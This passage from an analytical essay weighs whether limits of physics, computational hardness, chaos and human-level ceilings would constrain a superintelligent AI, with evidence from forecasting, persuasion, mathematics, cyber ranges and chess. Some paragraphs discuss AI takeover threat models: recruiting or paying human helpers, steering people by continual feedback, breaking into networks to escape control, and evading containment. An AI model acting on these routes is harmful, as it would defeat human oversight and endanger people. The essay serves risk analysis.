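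The physics behind this has not held up well. In 2023 Cannell and two others put up prize money for the best technical arguments about it, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results. One winning entry calculated that 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat, some 200 times less than Cannell's theoretical lower bound of 10. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, criticised the model behind the bound, which treats a wire as a chain of tiny tiles, each using the energy Landauer's principle requires to copy a bit to the next. Byrnes pointed out that the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so there is no copying that would require this energy. The organiser, who had previously given a talk supporting Cannell's view, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

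Jess Riedel, a physicist whom the funder Open Philanthropy consulted, also thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert, another physicist it consulted, notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its length, and expects this to be very far from the theoretical optimum (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

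But nobody could wire a chip with coaxial cable. Wires in real processors do use about 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, for engineering reasons, so Cannell may be roughly right about the computers that people can build in the near future. In a dispute over *the brain is not close to thermodynamic limits*, a rebuttal by a third prize-winner, DaemonicSigil, he restricts his claim to conventional computers. He sets aside reversible ones, which avoid erasing bits and which almost nobody is trying to build. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the claim one about current engineering rather than a law of physics, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at engineering.

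Even if Cannell is right, his limit applies to the energy used per operation, not to the number of operations. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 100 million brains, and if it were only a thousandth as efficient as they are, it could still do the work of 100,000. The limit also doesn't restrict how useful each operation can be. A commenter on Cannell's second post asked why software couldn't improve a great deal without more computing, since Einstein was much better at physics than the average person and had much the same hardware. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that evolution has searched the possible designs so thoroughly that a sudden large gain in software is unlikely. That may be true, but it is a guess about algorithms and doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

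He specifically doubts that an AI could improve itself by several orders of magnitude within days or hours, and high-end chips do take months to order and build. He still expects AI systems to think much faster than people and to transform the world.

### Thinking speed

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. The estimate depends on how many transistor operations in a row it takes to reproduce one neural spike. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement supposes 1,000, which is meant to be generous. That figure allows for a pulse that changes strength 999 times, with each change depending on the last, but it doesn't cover the work of deciding whether to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how many transistors this takes, but that they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in series. The calculation also assumes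 circuits designed for the job and leaves out memory and energy.

Cannell's estimates fill some of these gaps. He accepts that signals in computers are about a million times faster than in brains, and thinks brains are slow because slowness saves energy. If power rises in proportion to speed, a machine as efficient as the brain but 1,000 times faster would use about 10 kilowatts, and one a million times faster would use 10 megawatts. Yudkowsky and Soares's machine would then use 100 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for an hour would cost $10 and produce about 14 months of thinking at human speed.

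The brain can be near the limit of energy efficiency and still be much slower than a machine, because the brain runs on energy from food and a company can use a power station. Heat is a more serious problem. A brain-sized machine running a million times faster than a brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun, though at 1,000 times the speed its heat per unit of surface would be similar to that of a current graphics chip. Faster machines would have to be bigger to stay cool, but they could tolerate the longer distances because their signals travel much faster than a brain's.

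Existing chips are further from this than the transistor comparison suggests. Cannell estimates that a single graphics chip of 2021 had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at brain speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 chips would have enough memory, and they would also have the processing power for 1,000 copies. Running 1,000 minds at ordinary speed on those chips is much easier than running one mind at 1,000 times that speed. On such hardware, Karnofsky's population of copies is therefore more likely than a single very fast thinker.

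### Problems that are hard for any solver

Theoretical computer scientists study how much more computing a problem needs as it gets bigger. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives a simple example. There are n on/off switches and a list of rules, each about at most three of them. One rule might be that switch 5 must be on if switches 8 and 9 are both on. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Checking one setting is easy, but the obvious way to solve the problem is to try them all. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many for any computer to check.

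Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It is "NP-complete", which means roughly that its solutions are easy to check and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem with easily checked solutions. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a closely related problem and about as hard. Most experts believe that no fast method exists (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

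If each extra switch doubles the work, a million times more computing lets you solve puzzles with only about 20 more switches, say 120 instead of 100, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If the work grew as the square of the number of switches instead, the same increase in computing would multiply that number by 1,000, from 100 to 100,000. The argument from complexity depends almost entirely on which kind of growth applies to the problems that matter.

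Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, thinks that hard problems are common enough to hold back any AI. In an essay for Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), Adams criticises people who fear superintelligence for basing their reasoning on "intelligence", which has no precise meaning, when "hardness" does. Results about hardness apply to a problem, and so to anyone who tries to solve it, however intelligent. Adams's model is cryptography, which protects messages by making eavesdroppers solve a hard problem to read them. In Adams's view, people could deliberately put hard problems in an AI's way, and AIs will keep running into natural ones even if they don't.

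Legg and Hutter have a technical definition of intelligence and have proved theorems about it, though nobody can compute the score, so Adams isn't quite right that no such definition exists. Adams has a stronger case that discussions of superintelligence often begin by assuming it has unlimited ability to process information, and argue only about what it could do in the physical world. Yet an AI that needed to break a well-designed cipher by calculation might fail.

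Mathematicians have proved that many problems are about as hard as one another, but the claim that these problems are hard at all is mostly conjecture. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts how three of the best-known conjectures were refuted within a few weeks in October 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero, as if a fixed share of the variables always had to be tried exhaustively. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. This is a little awkward for Adams, because finding proofs is itself a very hard problem in general, yet AI disproved a famous claim about what no solver could do.

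In practice, though, hardly anything changed. The new algorithms' running time depends on a constant that OpenAI did not work out. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, OpenAI's general bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, they find that the proof guarantees no gain on any puzzle small enough to write down. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many results that relied on the hypothesis survive almost unchanged if an older and slightly weaker conjecture from 1990 is true. Another of the fallen conjectures concerned how long it takes to check whether three of n whole numbers add up to zero. The new method takes time proportional to n^1.9992 instead of n², which saves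 about 1% for a million numbers, ignoring constants.

Physics doesn't seem to offer a way round hard problems either. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson surveys proposals for solving NP-complete problems efficiently, including soap bubbles, protein folding, quantum computers and travel back in time. He does not believe that any of them would work.

### Naam on designing minds

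The writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, applies this kind of reasoning to AI itself. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI of intelligence 2 can handle a difficulty of 2, so the best mind it can design has an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41. That is only about 70% of the first AI's intelligence, so there is no intelligence explosion.

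This rule can't be right as stated. As Gwern points out, the AI could produce a system as intelligent as itself by copying its own files. The rule also implies that a human team of intelligence 1 could never have built an AI of intelligence 2.

Naam's follow-up post repairs the second problem by assuming that an intelligence of 1 can build an intelligence of 2. An AI of intelligence 2 can then manage twice the difficulty that the human team could, so it can build an AI of 2.83. The next generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and none ever passes 4. This ceiling depends on how much computing and time each generation has, and with ten times as much it rises to 40. Gwern's main complaint is that Naam holds these resources fixed, though a capable AI would try to get more. Nobody knows whether the difficulty really grows as the square of intelligence, or what an intelligence of 4 or 40 would amount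 to in practice, so the model is not a good reason to conclude that AI will stop at a safe level.

### Gwern's reply to the argument from complexity

*Complexity no Bar to AI* also reconstructs the general argument that complexity will keep AI's effects small. Simplified a little, it goes like this:

1. Most of the problems that an intelligent agent needs to solve are intractable.
2. Agents can only solve intractable problems when the problems are small.
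3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern thinks the conclusion follows from the premises but doubts nearly all of them. The first rests on a confusion between the worst case and the usual one. A problem counts as intractable if no fast method gives the exact answer for every possible instance, but an agent seldom needs such a method. People have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities worldwide that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. One planning program solved a puzzle with nearly 20 million switches in 14.5 seconds because the puzzle came from a practical problem with a lot of structure. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse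 robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor.

Gwern disputes the third premise, noting that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster than the other because it has better code, specialised chips or more chips.

The fourth and fifth premises are about how much an advantage matters. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. Small advantages also add up. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would average 0.94 points per game against Carlsen at his peak. If we treat that as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

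In a passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. Robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not quick solutions to every hard problem. This seems to me decisive against any argument that infers safety directly from intractability, because a limit that applies to both sides doesn't determine which would win.

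Still, parts of Gwern's reply are weaker than they look. Constant factors and extra hardware help least when the work grows exponentially, which is where the critics' case is strongest. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, a millionfold advantage in computing lets an AI handle problems a thousand times larger. If the work doubles with each switch, the same advantage allows only about 20 more switches, and an AI would need better methods to get much further.

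The appeal to typical cases also has a gap. Aaronson observes in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for the best possible solution often leads to the hard instances. So a system that optimises harder may face fewer easy cases. Opponents can also choose hard cases on purpose, as cryptographers do. Approximation doesn't always help either. Brunner and colleagues show that, if the 1990 conjecture is true, getting within some fixed percentage of the best answer to one version of the switch problem takes nearly exponential time in the worst case.

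Most of Gwern's examples of small advantages come from races, markets and games, where the winner takes a large share of the prize. By contrast, a slightly better treatment for cancer saves slightly more lives. War may be more like chess, but that has to be shown. Gwern says that any one of the objections "destroys the argument". This is true if the argument is meant to prove that AI will have little effect, but the objections don't prove that AI will have a large effect.

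Cryptography is the best test of Adams's proposal, since its hard problems really do stop people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds by citing the methods of the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The agency rarely had to solve the hard problem, because it could intercept computers in the post to plant bugs, tap the cables between data centres, steal keys and put back doors into software. *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. This goes too far, and the piece itself later concedes that some ciphers would probably defeat even a superintelligence. It then asks why this would matter if the superintelligence could take you and your computer apart atom by atom. That assumes a technology nobody has, and a stolen password would have been a better example. Hard problems can protect a message or lock a door,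 but to contain an AI, people would have to make sure that every way out required solving one.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

An AI with unlimited computing power could still lack information. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson imagine a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must obey the laws of physics, and argue that it would do little better than people in some fields.

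Their main examples are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in the first measurement is δ, then after a time t it has grown to about

δ × e^(λt)

where λ is a constant that depends on how chaotic the system is. A prediction stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that anyone can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

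t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement brings steeply diminishing returns. An instrument a thousand times more precise divides δ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day and the gain is about ten days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for that place and time of year give a better forecast.

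Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement, so the measurement error δ can't be reduced without limit. Suppose each bounce in a game of pinball multiplies the error by five. Knowing the ball's position to within the width of an atom, instead of a millimetre, would be a ten-million-fold improvement, but it would let you predict only ten more bounces.

It is hard to see how any amount of intelligence could overcome this. A superintelligence might still predict averages and patterns better than people can, such as the climate rather than the weather on a given day. But Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

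The argument from chaos has also been applied to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. If it is, an AI could not predict in detail what someone would do far in the future, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. A commenter replied that people are easy to manipulate anyway. Fraudsters do it without a model of anyone's neurons, and their schemes can work even if they fail with most of the people they approach.

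Another commenter objected that the essay conflates the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient with the claim that it would not be far ahead of people. He imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. He argues that this AI could not forecast next month's weather either, but would still be far ahead of people.

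### Controlling what you can't predict

The most important reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent may not need to predict a system to control it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a line usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." You can't predict which way a broom balanced on your palm will fall, but you can keep it upright by watching it and moving your hand. Similarly, a good pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it.

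The equation shows why this works. Without corrections, the error grows for as long as the system runs, but if you measure and correct at regular intervals, it can grow only until the next correction. If errors double every day and you correct every hour, an error grows by about 3% between corrections. You can continue this indefinitely without ever predicting more than an hour ahead. In a chaotic system a small push can also have a large effect later, so control may take little force.

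Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued at length over the conditions for this kind of control. The agent has to know roughly what its pushes will do, and the pushes have to be strong enough to correct the error. It also needs continuing access, because a chaotic system stops following the plan soon after the corrections stop. People measure the weather constantly but can't control it this way because they have no adequate means of pushing it.

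Other agents make control harder still. As one commenter pointed out, people with faster feedback of their own can cancel out an AI's interventions even if they are much less intelligent, unless the AI can disable them first. They could also base some decisions on random numbers that the AI cannot influence. This makes it less plausible that an AI could start a long chain of events and rely on every person in it to react as planned. It is a much weaker objection to an AI that keeps watching and adjusting, as one already at work inside companies and governments could. That AI would need a steady supply of information about people and regular chances to act on it, and people could cut off either if they noticed in time.

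## How far above human performance there is room to go

Headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance, varies a great deal between tasks.

There can be little room to improve on human performance for two opposite reasons. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Any attentive adult can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not beat them. Other tasks are so hard that nobody can do them well. A person who calls a fair coin before the toss will be right about half the time, and a superintelligence would do no better.

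People sometimes cite extraordinary human feats as evidence that there is room above human performance. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* lists several, including a man who correctly guessed that a photo of plain blue sky came from Indonesia. Such feats show that most people perform far below what is possible, but not that the best people do. A commenter offers more relevant evidence, saying that AI systems trained on the same photo game have been much better than that man for years.

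### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few important tasks leave much room to exceed human performance. They think machines beat people easily at chess because people are slow, and that speed rarely matters as much elsewhere. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. At many other tasks, they argue, much of the error is "irreducible" because the outcome is partly random, and people are already near the limit.

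On this basis, they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own interests.

The forecasting prediction seemed likely to hold at the time. In June 2025 the best AI system came 25th in the Metaculus Cup, a contest where people and machines assign probabilities to future events. In September 2025 a system from the London company Mantic came eighth out of 549. A year later, AI systems took the top two places, as Agence France-Presse reported, and Mantic won. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) says Mantic beat 676 people.

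Eclibra also calls those people professional forecasters, which is probably wrong. Ben Wilson, an engineer who compares human and AI forecasters at Metaculus, cautioned in 2025 that most contestants were amateurs and that the contest had only 60 questions (reproduced in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). With so few questions, luck has a large effect on who comes first. The leaderboard in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows Mantic in fifth place on 20 August 2026 with 533 points and a different bot in first with 661.

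Metaculus also runs a comparison much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how it worked in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots, chosen by their results on separate questions, into another.

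For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes)

Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the averages per question:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
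| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that when the professionals gave 60% to what happened, the bots gave it 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) finds that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot, though professionals held six of the top ten places in summer, down from nine in spring.

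So the prediction has narrowly survived so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats the forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or soon to be. "Already" is too strong for forecasting against a trained team. But even if the prediction is right, the explanation given for it, that people are near the limit, may be wrong.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

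A machine that has just matched human performance may have reached the same limit as people, or it may be about to overtake them. The Metaculus scores are consistent with both. If the limit were the level of a good human team, scores would rise quickly and then flatten, and the change from spring to summer was small. But the two seasons are only a few months apart, and a system that was going to overtake people would also have to match them first.

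The test also isn't sensitive enough to rule out a fair amount of headroom. Suppose every event on the list really has a 70% chance of happening, and one team always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The better team will win by an average of only 2.2 points per question. In spring, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so either the bots or their opponents could have been about ten percentage points closer to the truth on every question without the comparison detecting it.

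Calling an error irreducible is also a problem because whether it can be reduced depends on what the forecaster knows. If a coin has already landed under a cup, the chance of heads is 50% for anyone who can't see it and either 0% or 100% for someone who can. Much of the uncertainty about an election similarly comes from existing facts that the forecaster doesn't have. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country might reduce this part of the error. As discussed in the previous section, chaos limits prediction even for a forecaster with excellent information, but this doesn't imply that the limit is at the level of ten professionals with three days to think.

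Other comparisons give mixed evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting contests. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that one system ranked just above the superforecasters on questions that come from prediction markets and similar platforms and often require judgement about one-off events. The benchmark's other questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table for these.

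If this second result holds up, people had not reached the limit of performance on that kind of question. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then, and that its results are more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. It does not think that AI has reached the top of the scale.

Prediction markets are harder to beat, since traders lose money when they are wrong. *The copier line* finds that of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, some of them AI systems, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown and could have copied, and none demonstrably beat it. Perhaps there is little room for improvement once thousands of people have bet on a question. However, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports meeting the founder of a forecasting company whose AI had turned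 $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, doubling the money about every two weeks on average. Alexander believes the story, but founders with bad results are less likely to talk about them, and a trader can also make money by reacting to news a few seconds before everyone else, which takes little foresight.

None of this tests the forecasts that would matter most to an AI trying to steer events, which are forecasts of what would happen if it took one action rather than another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander treats these conditional forecasts as an open challenge, even though he thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because we only see what followed from the action someone took. ForecastBench's longest questions also look only a year ahead, according to Eclibra.

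The bots have improved so quickly that they are more likely to surpass human performance than to level off near it, at least on questions that reward reading a great deal of public information. Where a busy market already exists, there is probably little room left for improvement. If the bots' score stays near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will be much more plausible.

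### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to assess because the result depends on what the other person stands to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that subjects in many experiments had nothing to lose. In one set of tests, subjects only had to state whether they believed something after talking to an AI. In others, the AI tried to get them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without special persuasion. Neither is much evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

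The largest experiments have mostly measured opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The average setup moved people's agreement with a position by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group, and the setup that combined the most persuasive methods moved it by 15.9.

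Their results suggest that models could become more persuasive, but that increasing their general ability is a slow way to achieve this. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, while a tenfold increase in the computing used to train it added only about 1.6 points. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. People also lose very little by changing a political opinion, so the experiment does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

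In the 2025 study *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn bonuses for succeeding. Quiz-takers went along with the AI about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60% of the time. Those whom the AI steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

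The quiz-takers acted against their own interests without knowing it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's wording leaves it unclear whether their prediction covers such cases. If it does, the experiment is evidence against the prediction, though the stakes were small and the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public rather than trained negotiators or fraudsters. If the prediction covers only people who know what they are giving up, the experiment provides almost no evidence about it.

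Historical cases have the same ambiguity. *Intelligence Is Not Magic* describes Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who convinced two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone. A commenter replied that surrender is often the rational choice for robbers surrounded by police, so Voss may have persuaded them to do what was best for them. Another commenter offered a better example, the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev, who won over his prison guards, though they had a good deal to lose, and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. This case shows that at least one person could do this, but not how much better than Nechayev anyone could be, or how often it would work on other guards.

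Good evidence about persuasion when the stakes are high will probably remain scarce, because it would be unethical for an experiment to try to talk its subjects into ruining their lives. But a dangerous AI, like a fraudster, could fail with most people and still succeed overall. If it approached a million people and persuaded one in a thousand, it would have 1,000 helpers, provided nobody reported it first. It could also pay them. Someone who rents out a server for a good price would see no conflict with their own interests, and the AIs in Karnofsky's argument about many copies recruit people partly in this way.

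### Mathematics

Mathematics offers much clearer evidence of room above human performance because mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had tried, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

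That is a success rate of about 9%. The failures on the other 91% show that this model had limits, but they are weak evidence about the limits of mathematics, since one prompt is a minimal attempt. Some of the 372 problems may have been open mainly because few people had worked on them, but not every recent result involved a neglected problem. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-made proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid acted on by an outside force, can break down in finite time.

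In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that people working without AI announced a separate proof of the generalised version on the same day. If that second proof holds up, unaided people could have settled the hypothesis too, and solving it is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than its fame suggests. The hundreds of results released in a single batch are better evidence, since no human group produces mathematics at that rate.

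The First Proof project gives some idea of how much extra spending improves AI systems' results on research mathematics. In this controlled test, the problems have been solved by mathematicians but not yet published, so no model can have seen the answers. Each system gets one attempt per problem, and about 30 expert referees mark the results without knowing who or what wrote them (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). First Proof reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems out of ten for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates several models including Astra, solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil thus solved two more problems at about 52 times the cost, which shows steeply diminishing returns. But each system had solved two fewer problems in the previous round, when it also cost more to run. In June, Howlett (2026) put the best score at six or seven in *AI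 scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

First Proof can't measure how far AI could surpass people, because people had already solved every problem in it. It does show how quickly AI is catching up, and that spending more on the same technology helps much less than waiting a few months for better technology.

Progress has been slower in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. It has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5, and a standard procedure turns this into infinitely many more solutions in fractions, starting with x = 129/100. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions it has, which is one here. In *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), Quanta Magazine reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches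 used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

Three steps in about three months is modest beside 372 problems in one release, but it is quick for this search, where the record rose only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank, and slow progress alone isn't enough to settle the question. If the highest possible rank is 33, the searchers have almost no room left, but if there is no highest rank, they have unlimited room.

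### Computer security

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can break into them. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest of these networks in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

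The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company might notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. But plenty of companies have worse security than this network, and many would not notice for some time.

Success in every run also means that the test can no longer measure headroom, because it can't show how much harder a test the model could have passed. The result does show that any ceiling on this skill is above the level needed to break into a hardened but undefended network. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

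What an attacker can do to software is limited by the flaws that exist in it. Even a superintelligence could not break into a program with no flaws unless it found another way in, such as a stolen password. At present that limit looks high. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which an OpenAI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give a user of a computer more control over it than they should have. People had missed these flaws even though Linux is among the most closely studied software in the world. The same system also drafted repairs, and every repair lowers the limit for attackers. How much room remains in ten years depends on whether defenders install fixes faster than attackers find flaws, as well as on how intelligent either side is.

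### Chess when perfect play draws

Chess is the standard example of a task at which machines far outperform people, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept it as one. They note that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. Yet there is a firm limit to how well any player can do at chess. Most experts believe that if both sides played perfectly, every game would be a draw. If so, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who made no serious mistakes.

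This puts a limit on ratings. Suppose someone manages to draw a fraction d of their games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 1 − d/2 points per game on average, and the standard rating formula turns this into a lead of

400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d) points

A perfect player's lead over an opponent is about 190 Elo points if the opponent draws half the games, about 510 if the opponent draws one in ten, and about 920 if the opponent draws one in a hundred. The lead is finite as long as the opponent can sometimes draw, and it shrinks as the opponent gets better at avoiding defeat.

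Measured by chess ratings, there was a lot of room above the best human player. In 2016 the program Komodo was rated 476 points higher than Magnus Carlsen's peak, so the ceiling must be at least that far above him if the two ratings are comparable. There is much less room above the best programs. They draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start them from lopsided positions to get decisive games. A chart of recent progress among the top programs might therefore show a plateau, and someone who saw only that chart could wrongly conclude that machines had levelled off near human ability.

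Handicap games show how large a disadvantage in resources greater skill can overcome. In January 2016, Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, starting each with a handicap, such as a missing pawn or several free moves for Nakamura. Komodo won one game and drew three, so its better play made up for about a pawn and a little more. Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A perfect player with only a king would lose to any competent club player with a king and a queen. Ordinary chess ratings don't account for unequal starts, and in a conflict with AI, people would start with most of the resources.

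### Where the risk arguments need headroom

| Field | Headroom above the best people | Use in a risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Unknown, probably small where a busy market exists | Long-range plans to gain control |
| Persuasion | Some when little is at stake, unknown when a lot is | Recruiting helpers and getting permission |
| Mathematics | Large | Indirect, through better AI and other technology |
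| Breaking into networks | Probably large while software has many flaws | Escaping control and seizing computers |
| Chess | Large | None |

The fields with the clearest headroom have quick and reliable feedback. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and an attacker soon knows whether an attack has worked. This feedback makes it easier for AI to improve and for researchers to see the improvement. In high-stakes persuasion, feedback is slow and experiments are hard to justify, so the lack of evidence for large headroom is only weak evidence against it.

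A low ceiling on forecasting would most weaken scenarios like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI secretly carries out a plan that nobody else could have thought of. If people can foresee political events about as well as anything can, the AI will often be surprised too. A low ceiling would do less to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a strong advantage in one or two respects might be enough. Network intrusion is the best candidate among these fields for such an advantage, but people can sometimes respond by switching machines off, and no test has yet shown what a model can do against a whole country that is trying to stop it.

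Karnofsky's argument about many copies and the argument for gradual disempowerment require only that AI match human performance. By the summer of 2026, a team of bots was already about as good as a team of professional forecasters. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is almost no room to forecast better than people do, that would not protect the forecasters' jobs.

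## Whether self-improving AI would keep accelerating

AI can have a lot of room to improve beyond human performance at a task and still take a century to do so. I. J. Good thought that once machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Later writers have tried to work out the conditions under which he would be right. They mostly disagree about whether each round of improvement would speed up or slow down the next.

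### Three accounts of self-improvement

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the problem as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort / resistance to improvement

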